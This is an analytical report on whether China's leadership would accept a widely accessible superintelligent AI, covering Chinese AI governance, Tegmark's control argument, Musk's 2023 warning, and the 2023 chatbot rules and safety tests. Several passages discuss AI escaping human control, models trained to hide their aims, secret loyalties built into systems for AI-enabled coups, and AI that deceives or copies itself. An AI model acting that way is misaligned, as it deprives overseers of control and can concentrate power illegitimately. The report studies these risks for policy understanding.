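# Would China's leaders accept a widely accessible superintelligent AI, and what follows for US-China cooperation?

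## The question and how China governs AI

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. As far as anyone outside the laboratories can tell, no such system exists. Companies in the United States and China build the most capable current models, known as frontier models. The Chinese companies do so under a one-party state that supervises what its citizens read and publish online. Whether China's leaders would want a superintelligence, or would let the public use one, affects how they will treat their AI industry and whether China and the United States could agree on limits that neither would accept alone.

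"The leadership" here means Xi Jinping and the top bodies of the Chinese Communist Party. Ministries, companies and researchers have their own interests, so a statement from one of them is weak evidence of what Xi wants.

Whether China's leaders would accept a widely accessible superintelligence depends on three things: whether they would want one built, whether they could expect to control it, and whom they would let use it. They could build one and restrict it to ministries, the army and a few licensed firms. They could also let hundreds of millions of people use today's chatbots and still be unwilling to build a system they doubted they could control. The question of control probably matters most for relations with Washington. If the leaders only wanted to keep a powerful system from their own public, they could do that without any other country's agreement. But if they feared that nobody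 could control such a system, they would have a reason to want American companies to hold back too, because an American failure could harm China.

Access can also be divided into two kinds, hosted access and open weights. With hosted access, people use a model through its operator's app, website or programming interface. The operator can filter answers, log questions, cut off a user or shut down the whole service overnight. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's trained parameters, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that anyone with enough computing power can then download the model and use it for any purpose, including cyber attacks. The developer cannot recall the weights once other people have copied them.

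Two more terms are easily confused with superintelligence. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, a lower bar than superintelligence. "Super intelligence" is now also the US government's term for AI in general. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* quotes the order's definition, which refers to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence and so may well cover a spam filter. Trump used the phrase during Xi's visit to Washington that month and claimed afterwards that Xi "loves it", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Far bigger than internet’: Trump doubles down on renaming AI ‘superintelligence’*,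 whose headline spells the term as one word. An American statement about "super intelligence" and China is therefore about AI in general, unless the context shows otherwise.

### Who decides, and what each body can order

Xi and the Politburo, the committee of senior Party officials that he heads, make the major decisions. The larger Central Committee approves the Politburo's proposals in closed meetings called plenums, usually with only small adjustments, according to the glossary in the Center for Strategic Translation's *Integrating Development and Security, Consolidating a Protective Barrier Around the State*. The Politburo also holds study sessions, where members hear from experts and Xi gives his view of the subject. Until 2026, Xi's most detailed remarks on AI came from these sessions, and outsiders saw only summaries, as Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies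 notes in DigiChina's *Forum*. Lower officials learn from the sessions what they should draft, although the sessions don't give companies orders.

The State Council, China's cabinet, turns the Party's line into national policy. In August 2025 it issued the "AI Plus" document, which sets a target of above 90 percent adoption for AI-driven devices and applications by 2030, according to Xinhua's *Local Chinese governments establish dedicated AI departments*. Companies aren't legally required to meet the target, but officials have to show progress towards it. Several local governments have since opened their own AI bureaus.

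Companies that serve the public deal mainly with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content. Its authority goes back to a Party group on cyberspace that Xi set up in 2014 with himself as chair. In his speech at the group's first meeting, *Build China into a Cyberpower* (Xi 2014), he asked for centralised leadership and called it "a long-term task" to keep online opinion "healthy and sound". Under China's 2023 rules for public chatbots, the CAC and its partner agencies can order a company to correct its service and suspend it if the company refuses.

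Other agencies are responsible for promoting AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's analysis of the 2023 rules lists the science ministry, the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's planning body. These agencies rely more on funding and plans than on prohibitions. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes an $8.2 billion state fund for AI start-ups, a national network to pool computing resources and state-backed laboratories in several cities. The NDRC does have one binding power over companies, through its office that reviews foreign investments for security risks and can forbid a deal.

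The commerce ministry, working with the science ministry, controls technology exports through a catalogue that lists what companies may not export and what they may export only with a licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that in recent years the catalogue has mostly covered fields in which China dominates world production, such as the processing of rare earths and battery materials. In October 2026 the two ministries proposed adding AI models and required companies to register such exports in the meantime. Because the catalogue governs who abroad may obtain a model, while the CAC is mainly concerned with what the model tells people inside China, the two sets of powers can conflict over the same product.

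None of these bodies is clearly responsible for dealing with a dangerous AI system. In Sinica's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026), a podcast recorded in Beijing, the speakers treated it as an open question whether the CAC, the NDRC or some new agency would take charge of AI safety, and they thought the US government had not settled who would do so either. The Chinese state can also do more than its formal powers suggest. Webster assumes the government could stop a Chinese company from publishing a model "through legal or other means", and it is hard to imagine a large Chinese firm ignoring a private request from the Party.

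### Equal weight for development and security

Chinese officials' standard answer to the conflict between growth and control is that development and security carry equal weight. Xi asked for a balance of the two in his cyberspace speech of February 2014. Two months later, in the speech published as *A Holistic View of National Security* (Xi, 2014), he called development the foundation of security and security a precondition for development. He also named political security as the "fundamental task" of national security work. In Chinese usage, political security primarily means the safety of Party rule.

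This lowered the priority of growth. Deng Xiaoping had rallied the Party in 1992 around the slogan that development is the fixed principle, and officials had followed it for decades. The Center for Strategic Translation traces the new wording through Party documents and finds that it spread slowly. For several years it appeared only in texts on security, and the 2016 Five-Year Plan still called development the "first priority". The 2021 plan was the first to give the integration of development and security its own section. A few months before that plan came out, Chen Wenqing, then head of the Ministry of State Security, explained the change in the *People's Daily*, comparing development and security to the two wings of a bird. He had an interest in the change because it brought his bureaucracy into economic planning.

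The same formula raised the standing of security in economic planning, where growth had come first, but it raised the standing of growth in AI rules drafted by the CAC, the content regulator. The formula was absent from the CAC's draft chatbot rules of April 2023 and was added in the final version that July. Article 3, in ETO AGORA's English text of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, has the state "placing equal emphasis on development and security" and provides for "tolerant and cautious" management of the technology. The Future of Privacy Forum counts the article among three pro-business additions.

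The formula includes no rule for trading development against security, so an official who must choose between a faster launch and a safer one can quote it in support of either. According to the Center for Strategic Translation's *Uphold the Integrated Planning of Development and Security*, the Party's study guide on national security spends a chapter on the phrase because so many officials struggle to apply it. Webster seems right that the government knows the two aims can conflict and insists on having both anyway. Finding out which one gives way requires looking at each case.

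### What "controllable" can mean

Chinese policy documents also require AI to be *anquan kekong*, "secure and controllable". Both terms are ambiguous. *Anquan* means both safety and security, and official translations switch between the two without much consistency. Arcesati points out that *kekong* (可控) can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. It can also mean that humans stay in control of the AI. A chatbot that discusses forbidden history is uncontrollable in the political sense, and a program that always obeys its operator but runs only on American chips is uncontrollable in the sense of technological dependence. Most AI safety researchers worry about losing human control, as when an AI agent ignores its operator's order to stop.

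*Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (Sheehan, 2026) traces how the mix of meanings of "controllable" has changed. In the 2010s, officials used the word for a vague idea of state control over the whole chain of AI technology. Explicit concern about humans losing control of AI came in the early 2020s. Sheehan believes the standard sentence, that AI must always remain under human control, first appeared in a set of ethical norms that an expert committee of the science ministry published in 2021. Two years later it was in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi launched himself. More recently, officials have also applied "controllable" to industrial systems. The opposite term, *shikong* (失控) or "loss of control", has a similar range of meanings. Sheehan has seen it used for AI-run industrial equipment going wrong, which is a reason to interpret Xi's own use of it in July 2026 carefully.

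Day-to-day regulation still mostly concerns the political sense. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) finds that Chinese authorities concentrate on information security and on keeping AI output within the content rules, and much less on systems that might escape human direction. Even terms that sound like accident prevention can concern speech. Sheehan notes that China's first technical document on "emergency response" for generative AI dealt mainly with content risks, with some attention to data, cybersecurity and tampering.

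A demand that AI be controllable in the political sense is evidence about access, meaning what the public may ask a machine and what the machine may answer. Only a demand for human control over the system itself is evidence that the leadership doubts it could direct a superintelligence. A text that just says "controllable" may not be evidence of either.

### How the state controls speech online

China already had a working system for supervising online speech when chatbots arrived. That system starts by identifying users. Since 2017, the Cybersecurity Law has required companies to verify customers' identities before providing a phone line, an internet connection, a messaging account or a place to post. Users may appear under a nickname, but the platform and the police can connect it to a real person.

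The law makes platforms answerable for what their users publish. A company that finds forbidden material must stop it from spreading, delete it, keep a record and report it to the authorities. The categories of forbidden material are broad and the penalties fall on the company, so platforms have good reason to delete too much. Private firms therefore do most of the censoring, at their own expense, with automated filters and large staffs of moderators. The state also blocks many foreign websites and services, which keeps most users on domestic platforms that follow these rules.

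A hosted chatbot fits into this arrangement easily, because it has an operator whom the CAC can hold responsible. Open-weight models fit less well, because someone can download one and run it on a private machine without going through an operator. Webster thinks this gap is narrower than it looks. The most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, developers build some political restrictions into the weights before release, and anyone who wants to reach a large audience with the output has to use platforms with identity checks and surveillance. His argument is about the spread of ideas, and it is less reassuring about a model that can do harm without an audience, for instance by breaking into computer networks.

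### Reading a closed leadership

The Politburo publishes no minutes, so outsiders have to infer its members' goals from their public statements, their plans, what they require and what they leave unregulated.

Speeches are the most plentiful evidence and the easiest to overrate. A speech by Xi commits him to little, and it is often meant for several audiences at once, including foreign governments and investors. But Sheehan observes that people throughout the Chinese system use Xi's phrases to advance their own aims in regulatory fights and grant applications, so a new phrase can shift money and staff even when its meaning is vague. Changes in wording over a longer period can also be informative. The Center for Strategic Translation treats inconsistent slogans as a sign of struggles over policy in Leninist systems, and it suggests that the slow spread of the development-and-security formula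 may show the limits of Xi's power in his first term. Observers could learn the most from that phrase after it entered the Five-Year Plan.

Plans are stronger evidence of what China's leaders want than speeches, because budgets and careers depend on them. Binding rules are stronger still, because officials have to enforce them and companies have to pay to comply. Comparing a rule's draft with its final text can also show who gave way, as it did with Article 3 in 2023. But rules are imperfect evidence, since a ministry may write one to suit its own purposes and then enforce it loosely. The strongest evidence is a choice in which the leadership gives up one thing it wants for another, such as commercial growth for tighter control or the reverse. A government reveals a preference between openness and security when it forbids a profitable product or tolerates a risky one, but not when it praises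 both goals.

Inaction is harder to interpret. Webster argues that officials cannot have considered the open release of the leading Chinese models of 2026 an unacceptable risk, because the government could have stopped it and did not. The inference is sound, but it assumes that the right officials were paying attention and could agree. It also covers only the models that companies have released. Tolerating the open release of a system that writes software and answers questions does not mean that China's leaders would accept the release of one that outperforms their own scientists, generals and censors.

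## Musk's warning to Beijing and the argument from control

Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks China's leaders would not want a superintelligence even for themselves. He heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that called in 2023 for a pause in developing the most advanced AI. CNBC's *China's AI balancing act* reports that in 2024 he supported his view by recounting what Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, had told him about a "high level meeting" with Chinese officials in early 2023. According to Tegmark, Musk warned them that once AGI existed, the superintelligence would control China, rather than the Communist Party doing so. Tegmark said that some of the officials "really hadn't thought about that", and that China issued its first AI regulations less than a month later.

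Tegmark says AGI, but it makes more sense to read him as talking about superintelligence, since an AI that merely matched humans might not be able to take over a country. The story's ending, in which officials write binding rules within weeks of Musk's warning, matters most because it would show that the warning worried them. Nodding at a famous investor's warning would have committed them to nothing. Musk almost certainly did give the warning, but the dates don't support the claim that it led to the rules.

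### What Musk said, and when

Musk gave his own account at least three times in 2023. On 5 June, a few days after returning from China, he said in an online conversation with the presidential candidate Robert F. Kennedy Jr. that he had productive discussions with senior leaders about AI risks and the need for oversight. The Hindu's *Elon Musk says China will initiate AI regulations* (2023) notes that he did not elaborate on the rules he expected. On 12 July he told two members of the US Congress that Chinese leaders had seemed to take seriously the idea that a superintelligence could displace the Party. He added that no government would want such a machine to remove it from power, according to NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, 'Superintelligence,' and China*.

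Musk gave the fullest version to Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, that September. In the transcript, Rev's *Elon Musk and Benjamin Netanyahu Talk AI and Anti-Semitism* (2023), Musk recalls telling the Chinese leaders that a sufficiently powerful superintelligence could end up in charge of China if "care is not taken". Tegmark's retelling leaves out this condition. An official who heard Musk's version could have concluded that China should take care without concluding that it should never build superintelligence.

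Musk was in China from 30 May to 1 June 2023. MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk’s quiet, untweeted China trip* (2023) reconstructs his 44-hour visit from official notices and sightings. He met the foreign minister, the ministers in charge of commerce and technology, and the Party secretary of Shanghai. Reuters reported that he also met Ding Xuexiang, the Party's sixth-ranking official, though neither side made the meeting public. Xi is not among the officials he is reported to have met. Tegmark placed the meeting in "early 2023", but International Intrigue's *Musk visits China for first time in three years* rules out an earlier trip that year.

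By then the rules were nearly finished. The CAC had published a draft on 11 April, seven weeks before Musk arrived, and the public had until 10 May to comment. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the draft as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. According to the order at the head of the final text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the agency approved the rules on 23 May, a week before Musk's plane landed. It published them six weeks after he left. Butts, in *Elon Musk says China is ‘on team humanity’*, reports that this was the Thursday after Musk's Wednesday conversation with the congressmen, a coincidence that may have helped the story spread.

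China had already regulated AI before these rules. Rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what a user sees next in an app, took effect on 1 March 2022 (Toner, Creemers and Webster, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, 2022). In November 2022 the CAC adopted rules on deepfakes and other synthetic media, the *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022), which took effect the following January. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) traces the second set to a craze for face-swap videos, which set off discussion in the bureaucracy between 2017 and 2020.

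The April 2023 draft has an equally ordinary origin. DigiChina's *How will China’s Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* says it followed the sensation over ChatGPT and Chinese companies' scramble to offer something similar. MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a timeline of Chinese policy, says the draft built on the synthetic media rules and reflected the CAC's concern with online content.

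A weaker version of Tegmark's claim is harder to rule out, because officials could in principle have changed the wording of the rules after Musk's visit. Several ministries had to agree to the final text, and the ministers of science and of industry both signed it on 10 July, so Musk had probably spoken to one of the signatories. But the final rules were easier on companies than the April draft, which would be odd if Musk had frightened the people who wrote them. They also exempt companies and institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public, which a government worried about AI seizing power would be unlikely to do.

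Chinese officials most likely told Musk about rules they had already prepared. The Malaysian Insight's *Musk says China detailed plans to regulate AI* (2023) reports his first comments on the trip this way. The story then changed somewhere between Musk and Tegmark, so that Musk was credited with causing the plan.

Musk's impression that the warning resonated is weak evidence too. His Shanghai factory made more than half of the Teslas sold worldwide in 2022, so he had reasons to flatter his hosts, and they had reasons to agree with him. He also needed Beijing to be receptive for his campaign to regulate AI. He told Netanyahu that when he urged Western leaders to regulate it, the most common objection was that China wouldn't.

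### The argument without the anecdote

Tegmark's argument can survive the loss of the story. In the CNBC interview he said that the Chinese government would have an incentive not to build AGI "even if the U.S. didn't exist", because it wants to stay in control. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. China's leaders care more about keeping power than about anything AI could give them.
2. They believe that nobody could control a superintelligence.
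3. So they would choose not to build one, even without a foreign rival to worry about.

The conclusion also assumes that people can get almost everything they want from AI without building superintelligence, as Tegmark argues in his essay *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He divides AI into AGI and "tool AI", by which he means systems that people can control and that help them with specific goals, such as designing drugs or driving cars. Military AI also counts as tool AI for now, because generals don't want to lose command of their weapons. If tools can provide almost everything people want, a government that gives up superintelligence loses very little. But if superintelligence would bring wealth or military power that no collection of tools could match, leaders would give it up only if they feared losing control more than they wanted those gains.

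Craig Addison, a news editor in Hong Kong, had already seen the problem for the Party when most experts still thought superintelligence was decades away. In the South China Morning Post's *Here’s why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*, he observed that Chinese censors routinely ban supernatural stories from film and television, which he thought was because such stories suggest there are forces the Party cannot control. He also recalled that a Chinese web platform had withdrawn a chatbot for its answers. When someone asked it what the Chinese dream was, it replied that it was to live in America.

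But Addison drew the opposite conclusion to Tegmark's. He thought Beijing would have to compete for superintelligence because the Americans and others were trying to build it, even at the risk of releasing a power it couldn't control. His chatbot is also better evidence about how Beijing would view public access to a superintelligence than about whether it would build one. The platform switched the chatbot off without trouble, and the authorities were embarrassed because the public had been talking to it.

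### Keeping power sometimes means taking risks with technology

Few people who study China would dispute that the leadership puts its own rule first. Xi has called political security the fundamental task of national security work. Yet the Party also relies on growth, jobs and national strength to stay in power, and these can require it to loosen its control over technology.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a cycle in Chinese AI policy since 2017. A "Go-Go Era" of heavy investment and minimal regulation lasted until early 2020. The government then cracked down on technology companies until late 2022, when it loosened its restrictions to help the economy and let Chinese companies catch up with American ones. According to Carnegie, China's leaders use technology for growth when they feel vulnerable and reassert ideological control when they feel strong. Musk arrived in the middle of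 the catch-up period, which is another reason to doubt that he prompted a tightening.

This complicates Tegmark's argument. A leadership that cares only about staying in power might still build a dangerous system if it thought falling behind was more dangerous. The cycle suggests that fear of weakness has tended to make Beijing more permissive. It is a less useful guide to the present, because since early 2025 China's technological confidence and economic growth have moved in opposite directions for the first time in the period. The Carnegie analysis predicts that this will make Beijing's next moves harder to anticipate.

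### Do China's leaders think a superintelligence would be uncontrollable?

Tegmark argues in *The Hopium Wars* that AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it. He says most work on making AI safe trains a model not to say harmful things rather than not to want them, which may only produce a model that hides its aims. He adds that the first AGI will probably combine a language model with memory, other software and tools, and that research on controlling such combinations has barely begun.

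Many researchers share the worry, though fewer are as confident as he is. The Future of Life Institute points out that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a warning that AGI could cause human extinction. Their companies are trying to build it, so they presumably think they have a reasonable chance of keeping control. China's leaders could hear the same warnings and come to the same view about their own laboratories. Tegmark's argument depends on what those leaders believe, whether or not they are right.

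Their AI rules provide little evidence of what that belief is. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment points out in The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) that California's AI law requires companies to plan for a system exceeding human control, whereas China's rules mainly cover information and data. The leadership may not be worried about losing control, or it may consider the danger too distant for a rule on chatbots. Xi's speech of July 2026 is better evidence that he takes the danger seriously, but it is ambiguous. According to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, an essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before gave human control a broad meaning that includes preserving human judgement and power. A leader could therefore call for human control without imagining that a machine might overthrow him, because he worries that officials will rely too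 heavily on machines.

The Party's experience with the internet also gives its leaders grounds for confidence. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a consultancy, told CNBC that she would not count on China to limit its AI out of fear for Party rule, because people had made similar predictions about the internet and "they all proved to be false". She expects China to try to dominate AGI while building a regulatory system that limits what AGI may do inside the country.

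The internet is a good precedent for public access to a superintelligent AI, but a much weaker one for control of the AI itself. Many people expected the internet to end censorship, but the Party preserved censorship by making private companies responsible for their users. However, the internet has no aims, and the CAC never had to control something that could outsmart it. The companies that run Chinese platforms obey because the state can fine them or arrest their managers, and no one knows what the equivalent would be for a system much smarter than the officials supervising it. Still, leaders who succeeded in controlling the internet may well expect to control AI too, even if the resemblance is superficial. So Schaefer could be right about what Chinese leaders will do, and Tegmark could be right about what would happen to them.

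### How sure they would have to be

Suppose for the moment that China has no rival. Let *p* be the chance, as the leaders see it, that they could keep control of a superintelligence. Let *G* be what they would gain over their present position if they did, and *L* what they would lose if they didn't. Building it looks worthwhile to them when

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which is the same as *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

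If losing control would be nine times as bad as success would be good, China's leaders should build only if they are more than 90 percent sure of staying in charge. If the two are equally large, they need only better than even odds. The formula is crude, since nobody can measure these quantities and leaders don't reason this way, but it shows where people disagree. Tegmark thinks *p* is very low and *G* isn't much more than tool AI would bring anyway. Someone who thinks either number is much higher can accept that the Party wants to stay in power above all and still expect it to build.

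It also suggests that a secure ruler should be more cautious than an insecure one. Leaders who already govern without serious opposition have less to gain from a machine that guarantees their position, and more to lose. Leaders who expect to fall within a few years might accept poor odds. A foreign rival also affects the decision, because holding back would not preserve the present position if someone else built a superintelligence first.

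As Musk said, no government wants a machine to unseat it. If fear of losing control were enough to make a government give up superintelligence, the American government should have stopped its own companies from building it by now. Tegmark accepts that his argument covers both countries. He hopes that each will first set national safety standards to protect itself from its own companies, and then work with the other to bring in the rest of the world. So far the United States hasn't taken the first step nearly as forcefully as we would expect if his argument were right, and it is hard to see why China must.

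Tegmark compares AGI to an unapproved drug, which a company may sell once it has shown that the drug is safe. He isn't asking any government to give up AGI for good. A Chinese leadership that followed his advice would keep funding research on how to control a superintelligence, and would build one once it was satisfied with the results.

### What an obedient superintelligence would offer a ruler

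Mike Gallagher, the Republican who then chaired the House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party, made the opposing case in the July 2023 conversation with Musk. He replied that even if Chinese leaders took the warning to heart, Xi would use AI to cement "totalitarian control". Edgerton reported that Gallagher gave the example of technology China already uses to control the Uighur population in its western region. Gallagher was a political opponent of Beijing and had no special knowledge of its plans for superintelligence, but he was right that AI doesn't have to threaten an authoritarian government, and so far it has mostly been useful to China's.

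Authoritarian rule may even help a country's AI industry. The Week's *Will China win the race to become the AI superpower?* cites an article in the *Harvard Gazette* on how autocratic governments collect huge amounts of data and can pass it to favoured companies. In *AI-tocracy*, published in 2023, the economist Martin Beraja and three colleagues matched Chinese local authorities' contracts for facial-recognition systems with records of protests in the same places. They found that authorities bought more of the technology after unrest. People protest more in good weather, but good weather brought out fewer protesters in places that had already bought more facial recognition, which suggests that the technology deterred protest. The companies that won the contracts then produced more new software, including products for commercial customers.

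The study is good evidence that AI can help an authoritarian state suppress protest while the state helps its AI companies grow, but it can't show that the same would happen with a superintelligence. A facial-recognition system identifies people, and police officers decide what to do about them. The system has no plans of its own and could not use the police against the Party. Local governments also understood the product they were buying, so their decisions reveal little about how Xi would weigh a machine that nobody understands. The study covered protests by ordinary people, whereas many authoritarian rulers lose power to colleagues. Even today's surveillance may work less well than the study suggests. The Week mentions considerable scepticism about some of the newer techniques, such as systems meant to record people's faces and judge their state of mind.

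A superintelligence could do far more for a ruler if it obeyed him. It could read every message and watch every camera, replacing the large staffs of moderators and police who do this now. It might also help central planners, who have always struggled because the people who know what a factory can produce have reasons to lie about it. Chinese local officials have a long record of inflating their figures. A machine with direct access to bank accounts, power meters and shipping records could catch many of those lies. It is less clear that it could discover what people want to buy without markets.

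The largest attraction is probably that the ruler would need fewer people. Every dictator depends on soldiers to fire, officials to carry out orders and workers to turn up, and any of them may refuse. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The leadership found other commanders, but it had to worry that more might refuse. Machines that could fight, administer and produce would remove that worry, along with much of the reason to keep the population content.

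In a comment below Tegmark's essay, a reader argues that much of the Western debate is about whether losing control of AI is more dangerous than permanent authoritarian rule. A Chinese leader sees only the first as a danger, because he hopes AI will keep his own party in power permanently. He therefore weighs the risk of losing control against the benefit of permanent rule.

A ruler who no longer needs soldiers or officials would, however, depend on the AI that replaced them. If it stopped obeying, there might be no army left that could take back control, and no administration that still knew how to run the country without it. So the changes that make exclusive possession of the AI attractive also make losing control of it harder to survive.

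### Who inside the Party would hold it?

Even if China's leadership collectively owned a superintelligence, particular people would hold the passwords, choose the training data and give the daily orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how such people could seize power. Coups have traditionally needed many participants, and they fail if enough soldiers and officials refuse to join. Advanced AI could remove this check by doing those people's work. The paper describes three ways this could happen: leaders could openly build AI systems loyal to them personally, someone could build a secret loyalty into a system that appears to serve the state, or a small group could gain exclusive access to capabilities nobody else can match.

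The same danger could come from an engineer or a security chief with a perfectly obedient system. For most members of the Politburo, then, a superintelligence under a rival's full control might be as frightening as one under no human control. They could try to divide control, for example by requiring several people to approve any important instruction. That would make the system slower to use, and it would work only if they could check that no one had built in a way round it. Inspectors may find it almost impossible to rule out a hidden loyalty in a system much more intelligent than they are.

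Xi's position is different because he already dominates the Party, and a superintelligence that only he controlled would let him rely less on colleagues and generals. But he would have to trust the engineers who built it and, as an ageing leader, worry about who inherits it. Fear of a coup may therefore be more likely to delay a Chinese project, or put it under the top leader's personal supervision, than to stop it. Outsiders can't observe these calculations, and there is no public sign that the Politburo has discussed them.

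### Keeping it and sharing it

China's leaders have a strong reason to oppose an open-weight superintelligence whether or not they think it could be controlled, but they have a strong reason to give up exclusive possession of one only if they think control is impossible. If they think nobody could control a superintelligence, they have reason to reject it in any form, since a machine that escapes from an army laboratory is as dangerous to them as one that escapes from a public website. If they think its owner could control it, keeping one for themselves becomes very attractive, while publishing its weights would give the same power to dissidents, separatists, criminals and foreign governments.

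Hosted access lies in between. A state that could make a superintelligence obey could presumably also make it refuse to discuss politics, and might then let the public use it for medicine, engineering or schoolwork. The leaders would still be taking a risk, because a citizen might learn how to organise colleagues or avoid surveillance by asking a series of questions that each look harmless, and the filter would have to detect the purpose behind them. The Party could reduce this risk by offering the public a weaker model and keeping the strongest one for itself, much as it already gives officials reports that ordinary readers never see.

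Confining the system also has a drawback. Addison predicted that the first country to develop superintelligence would confine it for fear of losing control, and that a totalitarian government was more likely to do so than a company like Google. But he thought a confined system would be less capable than a rival's unconfined one, so China could develop superintelligence first and then lose its advantage to whoever developed it second. Leaders who distrusted their own system would have to decide how much of that advantage to give up to keep it under control.

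Research on control could therefore make Beijing more willing to build a superintelligence. If Chinese scientists showed that they could not keep an advanced system obedient, Tegmark's argument would become much more persuasive in Beijing. But if they found a method that seemed to work, the leaders would lose their main selfish reason for restraint just when a superintelligence looked most useful to them. If that method was flawed, they might build the system Musk warned them about while believing they could control it.

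## China's 2023 rules for public chatbots

China's government lets the public use capable chatbots if the companies running them can first show that the answers will be politically acceptable. The rules, called the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect on 15 August 2023. They are probably the best evidence of how the Chinese state handles wide public access to AI hosted by companies, because companies have worked under them for three years and researchers have measured what the resulting models will and won't discuss.

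### What the companies gained and what the CAC kept

The April 2023 draft set requirements that no developer could meet. Companies would have had to ensure that all chatbot output was true and accurate, although language models regularly produce false statements. They would also have had to guarantee the accuracy of their training data, which can run to trillions of words. If a chatbot gave a forbidden answer, the company would have had three months to retrain the model to prevent a recurrence. The draft also proposed fines of up to 100,000 yuan, or roughly $14,000.

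Under the final text, in ETO AGORA's English version, companies need only take effective measures to improve accuracy and the quality of their data. The CAC dropped the three-month deadline and the schedule of fines, but it gave up much less on politics. Article 4 still requires chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism and, nominally, democracy. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, quote the article's bans on inciting subversion, "harming the nation's image" and undermining national unity. The concessions companies won were mostly on requirements that were technically impossible to meet, with very few on those that were only expensive or embarrassing.

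The Measures exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so a laboratory that built a superintelligence for the army wouldn't have to file anything under them.

Under Article 17, a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing with the CAC before it launches. In practice this covers almost any general chatbot. Pan and Xu describe the requirement as government approval of every Chinese model. That slightly overstates it, because models for internal use are exempt, but for a public chatbot the filing works like a licence. By the CAC's count, 238 services completed it in 2024. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from a Central European institute that studies Asia, reports 611 services and 306 apps for November 2025. The CAC has accepted hundreds of chatbots, so it is evidently willing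 to let the public use them once it has influenced their answers.

### The test before launch

In February 2024 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, set out how to tell whether a chatbot is safe enough, which the Measures don't cover. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight come under "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, pornography and harm to the country's image. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate and useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

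A company starts with its training data. It takes a sample from each source, such as a website, and rejects the source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It then checks the assembled data and puts test questions to the model:

| What the company checks | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | none | 4,000 items | 96% free of the listed risks |
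| Training data, by software | none | 10% of all data | 98% free of the listed risks |
| The model's answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions it should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | refuses at least 95% |
| Questions it should not refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | refuses at most 5% |

The company checks the model's answers three times, using human reviewers, keywords and a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories). It can run the assessment itself or hire someone else. If it does the work itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal compliance all sign the report, which goes to the regulator with the filing.

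The authorities' aims are clearest in the questions that a model should not refuse, which cover China's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A developer therefore can't pass by making its chatbot decline every question about China. The chatbot has to discuss the political system acceptably and refuse only questions that are extreme or plainly meant to draw out forbidden content.

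A model could get every question on inciting subversion wrong and still reach the 90 percent pass mark. The question bank needs only 50 of these questions out of a minimum of 2,000, so missing them all would lower the score by about 2.5 percentage points. But the CAC doesn't rely on this score alone. Pan and Xu cite a Carnegie Endowment finding that specialised CAC teams audit models themselves and concentrate on politically sensitive questions. They also describe a CAC campaign from April to July 2025, after which the agency reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that another company, 360, had become better at blocking sensitive content.

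On 1 November 2025, a national standard replaced the TC260 document. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) keeps the 31 risks and the 90 percent pass mark as requirements. It moves the size of the question banks and the two refusal rates to an appendix of reference methods, which gives companies more room to argue that they can reach the same result in another way. Some of the companies that take the test, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, helped to draft the standard. Georgetown University's translators consider it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, given how fast Chinese companies release new models.

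The 2024 document also addressed human control of AI. It told companies to be cautious about systems that might deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves, but it included no test for any of these abilities. The national standard dropped the chapter of general provisions that contained this warning, and none of the 31 risks it lists concerns a system escaping its operator's control.

### One question from training data to log

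Suppose someone in Shanghai asks a chatbot who Liu Xiaobo was. Liu was a writer who called for an end to one-party rule, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 while in prison, and died in custody in 2017.

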